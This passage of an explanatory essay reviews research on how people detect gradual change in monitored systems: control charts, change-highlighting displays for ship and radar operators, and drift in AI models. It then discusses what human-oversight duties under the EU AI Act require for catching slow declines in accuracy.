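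*The effects of three statistical control charts on task performance* (2004) compared people's speed and accuracy with Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts that had nearly the same statistical performance. People found out-of-control points equally well on all three, but were consistently poor at identifying patterns in the process. They preferred the Shewhart chart, which plots the measurements more directly. The experiment did not test people against an automatic alarm on the same data, so it doesn't show how much faster the program would have been, but it suggests letting the program apply the CUSUM rule while the person looks at a plain trace of the readings.

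An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The valve on exchanger B could be opening because of scale, a new family on the top floor or a boiler that runs cooler than it did. The CUSUM total was last at zero on night 4, so the caretaker can ask what changed around then. A gradual drift probably started earlier, because deviations don't count until they exceed the allowance.

Then he has to decide how soon to act. The valve's 3 a.m. position rose by about 0.36 percentage points a night over the twelve nights. At that rate, it would go from 51% to fully open in about 136 nights. But if the morning showers need another 30 points of travel, the valve will reach its limit at breakfast time after 53 nights, which leaves him much less time to book the plumber.

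## Display aids that point out changes

A control chart raises an alarm about one signal, but a supervisor who returns to a panel after other work needs to find out which of dozens of readings have changed since the last look. Some displays therefore mark the changed readings and leave the supervisor to judge whether the changes matter.

### Arrows on a ship's control display

Drilling rigs and supply ships often have to stay in one place for days. A dynamic positioning system measures the ship's distance from a set point and adjusts the thrusters to hold it there against wind and waves. It is a feedback loop like the caretaker's, with thruster power in place of the valve position.

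In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (2018), Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen tested an aid for supervisors of such systems. Two experienced operators had said they look for changes in key readings. Operators were hard to recruit, so the participants were 22 students who had never done the job.

The screen showed nine readings, including wind strength, wave height, the power of two thrusters and the distance from the set point. Each fluctuated by about 2% around a preset value. Around the middle of each five-minute scenario, up to six readings could start to rise or fall, or a reading could freeze as if a sensor had failed. At the end a loud alarm sounded, and the student chose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach". The right choice depended on how many readings had crossed a fixed limit and how many had changed abnormally. For example,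 wind above 15 metres a second crossed a limit, and a rise of 3 metres a second was abnormal. The students could consult these rules throughout.

The aid put an arrow beside any number that had risen or fallen by more than a preset amount within the past five seconds. The arrow stayed even if the number then steadied. It showed the direction of the change, but the student still had to decide whether the change was abnormal.

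Each student did three scenarios in each of four conditions: with or without the aid, and with or without an interruption. In the interrupted scenarios, they spent about the last two minutes on an unrelated attention test and returned to the ship only when the alarm sounded.

| | Watched throughout, no aid | Watched throughout, aid | Interrupted, no aid | Interrupted, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 80% | 70% | 58% | 78% |
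| Time to a correct response (s) | 14.6 | 14.8 | 26.4 | 23.9 |
| Self-rated awareness (0–100%) | 64.3 | 63.7 | 58.5 | 64.8 |
| Mental effort (0–150) | 49.6 | 52.7 | 78.6 | 67.3 |

After an interruption, the aid raised the share of correct responses from 58% to 78% (t(21) = 3.31), or about 13 more correct answers out of 66. Students who had watched throughout did slightly worse with the aid, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The aid's effect depended on whether there had been an interruption (F(1,21) = 9.02, p < 0.01).

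The gain in speed is less certain. Interrupted students answered 2.5 seconds sooner with the aid (t(21) = 1.79), but this difference is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The aid had no reliable effect on speed in the overall analysis. Even with the arrows, interrupted students took about nine seconds longer than students who had watched without an aid. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows showed people what had changed but did not remind them what they had been doing.

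Awareness followed the same pattern as accuracy (F(1,21) = 15.18, p < 0.01), and after an interruption the aid restored it to the level of students who had watched throughout. The students rated themselves on ten statements after each scenario. The score adds their understanding to the attention they had available and subtracts the demands of the task, so an aid that makes the task feel easier raises the score even if the person understands no more. However, understanding alone showed a similar pattern.

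### Did the arrows add work?

The aid reduced students' mental effort after an interruption, from 78.6 to 67.3 (t(21) = 2.85, p = 0.01). When students had watched throughout, mental effort rose with the aid, from 49.6 to 52.7. The paper concludes that the aid increased workload in that condition, and raises the question of whether such aids should be on all the time.

The paper reports no separate test of this three-point rise, but its other statistics imply a t of about 0.8, below the 1.7 needed for significance even in a one-tailed test. The paper reports a significant interaction (F(1,21) = 6.65, p < 0.05), but that shows only that the aid's effect on workload differed between the two conditions. (Its closing section says the interrupted students found the aid more work, which contradicts its own results.) The students' comments afterwards are better evidence that the aid had drawbacks.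 They complained that the arrows annoyed them, gave them more to attend to and distracted them from the readings.

### What the alarm and the five-second rule leave out

The alarm told students when to assess the situation, so the experiment measured how well people judge readings when prompted, not whether they would notice a change without a prompt. The caretaker gets no such prompt while his heat exchanger fouls. The students also saw a new scenario every few minutes and expected changes, whereas an operator may wait months for a change.

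The aid would also miss slow drift, because it compares each reading with recent ones, so its baseline moves with the signal. Suppose the preset amount for thruster power was 15 percentage points, the change that counted as abnormal under the students' rules. A thruster that lost 15 points steadily over two minutes would lose only about 0.6 points in any five seconds, and no arrow would appear. The caretaker's valve moves by about 0.0014% of its travel in five seconds. Even an aid sensitive enough to flag a 0.1% change in five seconds would miss any drift slower than 72% an hour, and normal fluctuations would set it off constantly.

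Comparing each reading with the one from the caretaker's last visit would be better, but a drift too small to flag between visits would still go unnoticed. The aid needs to compare readings with a fixed reference, as a control chart does.

### A list of changes or marks on the display

Change History Explicit (CHEX) logs each change in a table beside a radar map, with its time, the aircraft concerned and a short description. Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map.

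*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes early tests of CHEX by its designers. In the first test, undergraduates watched a simulated airspace for threatening changes, interrupted by periods of mental arithmetic. With no aid, they correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes, and their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task. A plain list of changes helped, and linking the list to the map helped further, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not. On a crowded map, people whose list was linked to the map identified changes 40% faster than people with the circles.

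The second test, reported in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), compared more kinds of aid. Thirty-five people in five groups monitored about 50 aircraft through interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes. One group had no aid and one had CHEX. A third saw a small red triangle on each changed aircraft until they reported the change. The last two could replay the interruption at 20 times normal speed, and one also saw the triangles during the replay.

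People with CHEX missed no changes and made the fewest errors. Those with permanent triangles missed few changes but made more errors than any other group, because a triangle showed that an aircraft had changed but not how, and they often guessed. People with no aid and people with the plain replay both reported about 60% of the changes.

This is evidence that a description of a change works better than a bare mark, though each group had only about seven people and the designers were testing their own product. The studies did not test a trend line with the changed stretch highlighted, so they don't show that a table works better than one. Such a line would show the direction, size and start of a change, none of which a triangle on a map can show. In principle it also suits drift better than a table does, because a table logs a change at a particular moment and a slow drift has no such moment.

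Smallman and St. John leave open how software should select what to log. Their suggestions include logging when a value crosses a fixed limit, such as when an aircraft drops below 10,000 feet, and imitating the cells in the visual system that respond to sudden changes. Software that imitates those cells would miss drift, just as people do in change blindness experiments. A CUSUM alarm could instead create the log entry and estimate when the change began.

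### When the aid competes with other work

In CHEX's early tests, people only had to look for changes and deal with interruptions. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, rebuilt the table for a harder task. Fifty-one students at Université Laval in Quebec each played a radar operator on a frigate. They had to classify aircraft by threat, judge how soon each hostile one would arrive, shoot it down, and notice when a harmless aircraft turned hostile. Each student faced 128 of these critical changes over 64 minutes, and a change counted as missed if the student took no action on the aircraft within 15 seconds.

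Students with the table missed 14.9% of critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.30). Students with the table also rated their mental load higher, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 6.3 (p = 0.02), and hostile aircraft hit their ship more often (p = 0.008). Eye tracking showed that these students were also more likely to look at a changed aircraft and still miss the change.

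A second experiment removed the other tasks, so 39 new students only had to press a button when an aircraft turned hostile. The same table now helped. Students who had it missed far fewer changes (t(37) = 4.95, p < 0.001), responded faster (p = 0.047) and reported a lower mental load (6.0 compared with 7.2). They looked at the table 11.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% in the first experiment.

Whether a list helps therefore seems to depend on how much attention people have to spare. The first result may understate the misses, as Vallières and colleagues acknowledge, because a student could click on a changed aircraft within 15 seconds for some other reason. Oddly, the table hurt students' performance even though they hardly looked at it. The researchers suggest that repeatedly deciding whether to look at it took effort. They think that shrinking the radar map to make room for the table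 is unlikely to have mattered.

The table may have failed partly because of its design. It logged all 33 changes in each scenario, though only 8 were critical, and it made no sound. The table in the 2005 comparison logged only significant changes and announced each one with a pop. The Laval experiments show that an unfiltered, silent list can fail in a busy job, but a filtered list might have worked in the same test. Vallières and colleagues propose sorting the entries by importance, but warn that the sorting would introduce errors.

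The caretaker's situation is more like the ship experiment than the frigate. He does his other duties away from the panel, and when he comes back he can usually spare a minute to read a short list.

### Always on or on request

An aid that is always on can distract people, but one they have to request doesn't help them if they don't suspect a problem. The closest thing to a direct test is the comparison between the two groups with red triangles. People who saw the triangles all the time missed fewer changes than people who saw them only when they asked for a replay. But the second group also had to watch the replay, and their triangles disappeared when it ended, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having to ask.

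People may also be poor judges of when an aid is useful. St. John and colleagues found that the plain replay made people slower than having no aid, yet those who had it used it more than 30 times in each 15-minute scenario and kept doing so to the end.

Van der Kleij and colleagues would like the aid to switch on automatically when needed. They suggest tracking the operator's eyes, because people catching up after an interruption look at more objects, spend less time on each, and return to ones they have already seen. Neither this team nor the other researchers tested such an aid.

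A simpler option, which also rests on argument, is to record changes all the time but display them only when the person returns. The interrupted students in the ship experiment saw the arrows only when they came back, so this display would have looked the same to them, and it would have spared the other students the distraction. The caretaker's panel could do this by listing what has changed whenever he wakes the screen, so that he could see a drift without first suspecting one.

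### The present beside the past

The arrows and the table report changes. A display can instead show the current value with its history and let the viewer compare them. *The Now and Then* (Purdue, Bertini and Tory, 2026) tested ways of doing this in two online experiments. Participants saw 16 small line charts, each showing the last 15 readings from an imaginary factory machine.

In the first experiment (49 people analysed), some charts made the latest reading stand out. The most successful design enlarged the last point on the line in proportion to its value. With this design, people found the machine with the highest current output 28% faster than on plain charts, where the task took about 10 seconds.

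Emphasizing the latest value can make a trend harder to find. When people had to pick out three machines with rising output, three of the five designs slowed them by 13% to 19%. The design that slowed them most showed the latest value in a separate mark away from the line. Enlarging the latest point on the line caused no significant delay. None of the designs affected the search for falling output. Purdue and colleagues cannot say why, but they suggest that the larger marks at the end of rising lines may have interfered with the search.

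The second experiment (47 people analysed) added an acceptable range of 30 to 70 units a minute. Some charts showed it as a grey band behind the line, and others coloured the points that fell outside it. People found the machines that were currently out of range 32% to 34% faster with an enlarged and coloured last point than with a plain line and a band. They also made fewer errors with colour when looking back for machines that had been out of range earlier.

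For drift, this advantage may be misleading. A machine whose reading creeps from 50 to 69 stays grey, and the colour changes only after the machine has used up its margin. A band shows the line approaching the edge. Several participants suggested combining the two, but nobody has yet tested that here. The participants were members of the public looking at still images, and the questions told them what to look for, so the results do not show whether anyone would notice a drift on a live display.

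An acceptable range also differs from a fixed past reference. A valve that is 62% open is well within its limits, even if it was 50% open when the exchanger was clean. None of these experiments showed a current value beside an old one from the same machine under normal conditions. The closest evidence comes from the 2005 airspace experiment, where three rings marked fixed distances from the ship. People were faster to report that an aircraft had crossed a ring than to report other changes, because an aircraft just inside a ring had probably just crossed it. This difference disappeared with CHEX. The comparison is rough, since many of the other changes were harder to see for unrelated reasons.

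The case for showing a fixed reference therefore rests mainly on argument. If a panel shows "62% now, 50% when clean", operators can see the difference without remembering the earlier value or relying on an arrow, although the reference has to suit the season.

### Controller output beside control error

A panel could also show the controller output next to the control error. If the error stays flat while the valve opens by 12 points, the loop is compensating for something. The open valve alone might only mean that the water is too cold and the controller is still catching up.

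The ship display showed both thruster power and distance from the set point in every condition, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether showing them together helped. The students did have to read the two together, because their rules defined thruster power as abnormal if it fell or froze while the ship was moving away from its set point, which is a sign that the controller has stopped responding properly.

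The rules did not cover the opposite pattern, in which the controller uses more and more thruster power to keep the ship in place. If a thruster climbed from 50% to 94% of its power while the ship stayed put and the other readings were normal, the correct response was "OK". The first warning came at 95%, when the thruster had almost no power left. An operator trained on these rules would learn to overlook rising thruster power, the signal that best reveals hidden drift.

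The best evidence that noticing the controller's effort helps still comes from the icing simulation, in which pilots chose whether to hold the moving control column. The ship simulation could test this more cleanly if researchers made one thruster gradually lose thrust over an hour, showed thruster power to only half the operators, and left out the alarm.

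## Human oversight under the EU AI Act and drift in learning systems

The students in the ship experiment had an alarm that showed them when to look and written rules that defined what was abnormal. People who oversee an AI system at work often have neither. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, still requires that they be able to spot faults if the system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it belongs to a product regulated by other EU laws. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include remote biometric identification, and Annex I lists the other laws. The Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them.

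### What overseers, deployers and providers must do

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this task must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it so that they can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
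- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The article does not mention drift or set a time limit for detecting it. A slow loss of accuracy presumably counts as unexpected performance, but only someone who knows what performance to expect could recognize it as such.

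Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally each confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That may catch a wrong match, but it does not show either person whether wrong matches are becoming more common.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026, sets out deployers' duties. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system using the provider's instructions and keep any input data they control relevant and representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

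Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. If a deployer deletes all its logs after six months, it will have no logs from the start of a two-year drift to compare with recent ones.

The European Commission's *Article 72* places the broadest monitoring duty on providers. They must systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 is one of those requirements, so providers should also check whether human oversight still works.

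### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that fall under the product laws. AI in machinery moves to separate rules, which the Commission must bring into line with the Act's requirements by 2 August 2028.

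The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Article 72, so on a literal reading that article has applied since August 2026. This has probably had little effect so far, because the requirements that providers would check their systems against, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, are postponed.

The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Drift caused by changes in the world leaves a system's design the same, so a hiring tool that private companies bought in early 2027 could lose accuracy for years without coming under Article 14. The amended text also doesn't explain how to treat a long series of small updates that together make a large change.

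### How a learned model loses accuracy

The caretaker's controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote. A learning system derives its rule from past examples, and the rule can become less accurate without changing.

A hypothetical model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 90 days of going home. It is wrong about 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and 80% of patients are younger. Its overall error rate can rise in three ways.

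| What changes | Share of younger patients | Error, younger | Error, older | Overall error | What could reveal it before outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8% | – |
| More older patients arrive | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | The patients' ages |
| A new treatment alters younger patients' recovery | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% | Nothing in the input data |
| The provider updates the model | 80% | 5% | 40% | 12% | Running old cases through the model again |

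Statisticians call a change in the input data alone "covariate shift". *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) explains that without outcome data, this is the only kind of shift that anyone can identify. Its test uses a group of models that can abstain from making a prediction, and measures how often they abstain. Such a test could detect the older patients but not the new treatment, which leaves patients' records looking the same as before.

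Updates are a particular problem when the deployer uses a model that runs on the provider's computers. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers don't always publish what they have changed. The paper gives the example of a travel assistant that lists non-stop flights first for months, as instructed, but sometimes doesn't after an unannounced update. Software that monitors only errors and slow responses would miss the change. The paper recommends testing the model continuously, not just at release. Keeping the test cases the same provides a fixed reference for the model, but can't show that the patients or their treatment have changed.

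The hospital eventually needs patient outcomes to detect the other two kinds of drift, and outcomes arrive late. Suppose 500 patients go home each month, and the model's error rate rises from 8% by one percentage point a month. Chance alone moves the monthly rate by about 1.2 points, so the first clear increase comes in month three, when the rate reaches 11%. The hospital won't have all the outcomes for that month until the end of month six, 90 days after the last of those patients went home. By then the error rate for new patients is about 14%.

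Patient outcomes can also mislead people about a model's accuracy. If a correct warning prompts doctors to give a patient extra care, the patient may stay well, and the warning will look like a false alarm in the record. If staff catch and override the model's mistakes, the hospital's good results conceal the model's decline. The number of overrides is then like the caretaker's valve position, because it indicates how hard people are working to compensate.

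Measures that are available immediately, such as how consistent a model's answers are, can miss a decline in accuracy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested such measures on language models in long conversations. Accuracy fell within the first 20 turns even when the tasks did not get harder, before any detector had a normal period to use as a baseline. The replies became more alike and remained coherent, so a monitor set to raise an alarm when quality scores fell would have missed the failure. None of the detectors passed any of the study's three evaluations.

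### A sepsis model during the pandemic

In April 2020 the committee that governed clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software. The model warned staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, so both the model's inputs and their link to the outcome had shifted, and it raised spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine.

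The letter gives no accuracy figures and does not record who first noticed the problem or how long that took. Michigan confirmed its first Covid-19 cases in March 2020, so the hospital must have acted within weeks.

Wong and colleagues (JAMA Network Open, 2021) counted this model's alerts at 24 US hospitals. Early in the pandemic, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. A hospital can chart this ratio every day without waiting for outcomes. A rise doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since sicker patients would also produce more alerts, but it is a reason to check.

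This change was easy to notice because everybody knew that a pandemic had begun, and the model's errors were extra alerts, which interrupt people. If a model slowly began to miss more cases of sepsis, staff would get fewer alerts, and the change would be harder to notice.

### Do people notice when advice gets worse?

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) describes an experiment at Paderborn University in which 131 people classified images with advice they believed came from an AI. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others separated real photographs from AI-generated ones. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, with 24 images at each level, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

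People's ability to tell the categories apart, on a scale where 0 is guessing, fell from 2.0 to about 1.35 while the advice was poor, then returned to 2.0. The researchers asked about trust and distrust after every 48 images and at the end. The ratings had hardly changed the second time, after 24 images with advice that was 75% accurate. By the third time, after the blocks at 60% and 45%, trust had clearly fallen and distrust had risen. (The paper's abstract reverses the direction of both changes.) Trust did not recover when the advice improved. The researchers conclude that such changes in attitude require either long exposure or frequent errors.

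Those ratings suggest that people noticed the decline, but trust can fall for other reasons. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, people judged which colour was dominant in a display over 300 trials, with the help of automated advice. Trust fell when the advice went from 100% to 50% reliable, but it also fell when the advice improved from 50% to 100%. In a later experiment, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people got immediate feedback on their answers, and trust again fell in both groups. The Paderborn experiment had no group with steady advice, so some of the fall in trust there may also reflect a general decline over time. The timing is evidence against that explanation, since trust dropped only when errors became common.

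When advice gets worse suddenly, people seem to react quickly but incompletely. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves. Each person picked a move, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. For one group, the share of good suggestions dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of thirty trials. The group's share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then recovered to 33% over the last five. Their first choices showed no comparable drop, so the decline came from following the advice.

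Only 4 of the 48 people in Liu's individual analysis got back to at least 90% of their earlier level. That is a harsh standard, because they had reached that level with good advice they no longer had. They also had only ten trials in which to adapt. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether people cope better with a gradual decline or a sudden one.

A slow rise from a low error rate may be the hardest to notice, because successes keep rebuilding trust. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, a wrong identification of a pill changed pharmacists' trust by an average of 15.8 points and a correct one by 3.0. At those rates, trust would fall only if more than about 16% of identifications were wrong, so an aid whose errors rose from 2% to 10% would still be gaining trust. The calculation is crude because the adjustments became smaller with repetition and trust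 can't rise forever, but it shows how a person can react strongly to every error and still miss the trend.

People are better at judging single recommendations than at noticing slow drift. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians gave wrong recommendations much lower trust ratings than correct ones, before anyone told them which were wrong. But over 21 cases, their trust declined in one series and stayed fairly stable in another. Expertise doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice either. In data that Liu reanalysed, dermatology professionals judged 51% of difficult cases correctly on their own and 44% after seeing wrong advice. Non-experts' accuracy in judging art fell from 51% to 34%.

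Warnings and training had limited effect. The Paderborn researchers told half their participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These participants did no better overall, gained slightly less from correct advice, and were not clearly better at resisting wrong advice. In another dataset that Liu examined, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to assess it more accurately, but it did not improve people's answers when the AI was wrong.

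### Does Article 14 ask for the impossible?

On one view, the law gives people a task they cannot do. An overseer who sees one recommendation at a time, and no outcomes, has little chance of noticing that errors have risen from 8% to 12%. Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to make up for this, since the Paderborn warning had little effect. The 2026 amendment also softened the Act's general training duty, so providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

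The wording of Article 14 weakens this objection because it places the duty mainly on the provider, who must supply a system that people can monitor. If competent people cannot detect a decline with the tools they have, there is reason to doubt that the provider has complied. The experiments are therefore better evidence against relying on an unaided overseer than against the article.

On the other view, overseers can rely mainly on instruments and organisation to detect drift. The text of the Act supports this. Article 14 mentions interface tools and built-in measures, Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources, and Article 72 requires systematic data collection. A provider could rerun stored cases every night, compare the alert rate with that of a fixed reference month, and notify the overseer when the results or the rate changed.

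Some evidence suggests that people would respond to such information. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) showed people a confidence score based on how far new data differed from the data a health model had learned from. People trusted predictions with low scores less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. This was an online study of potential users' attitudes, so it cannot show what they would do in a clinic.

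This second view fits the text better, but the text permits more than it requires. Providers have to build in measures only "when technically feasible", and they may instead leave measures to the deployer. The deployer monitors the system based on the provider's instructions, so if those don't mention drift, a deployer could follow them and never check for it. The deployer's duty to suspend a risky system starts only when it has reason to suspect a risk, and slow drift doesn't give it one.

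Article 72 comes closest to requiring a check for drift, but it does not set a baseline, an interval between checks or a size of decline that matters. It also relies partly on data from deployers. The provider of the readmission model can test it on stored cases, but only the hospital has records of which patients came back.

Guidance could fill these gaps. The Commission must publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The template is voluntary, according to the amendment's preamble. The Commission is also to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among other subjects. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, already has a guideline on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, which refers to the Act's June 2024 text.

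Regulators will also need a way to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, or when an overseer sufficiently understands a system's limits, as an unsolved problem. Liu proposes a stress test that could help, in which the tester lowers the quality of the AI's advice in a planned way, then measures how much people's performance falls and how far it recovers. As with planted faults, a sudden drop like the one in the chess experiment would not test for slow drift. The tester would have to lower accuracy by a point or two at a time, over weeks of ordinary work, and record how many wrong decisions people accepted before someone raised the alarm.
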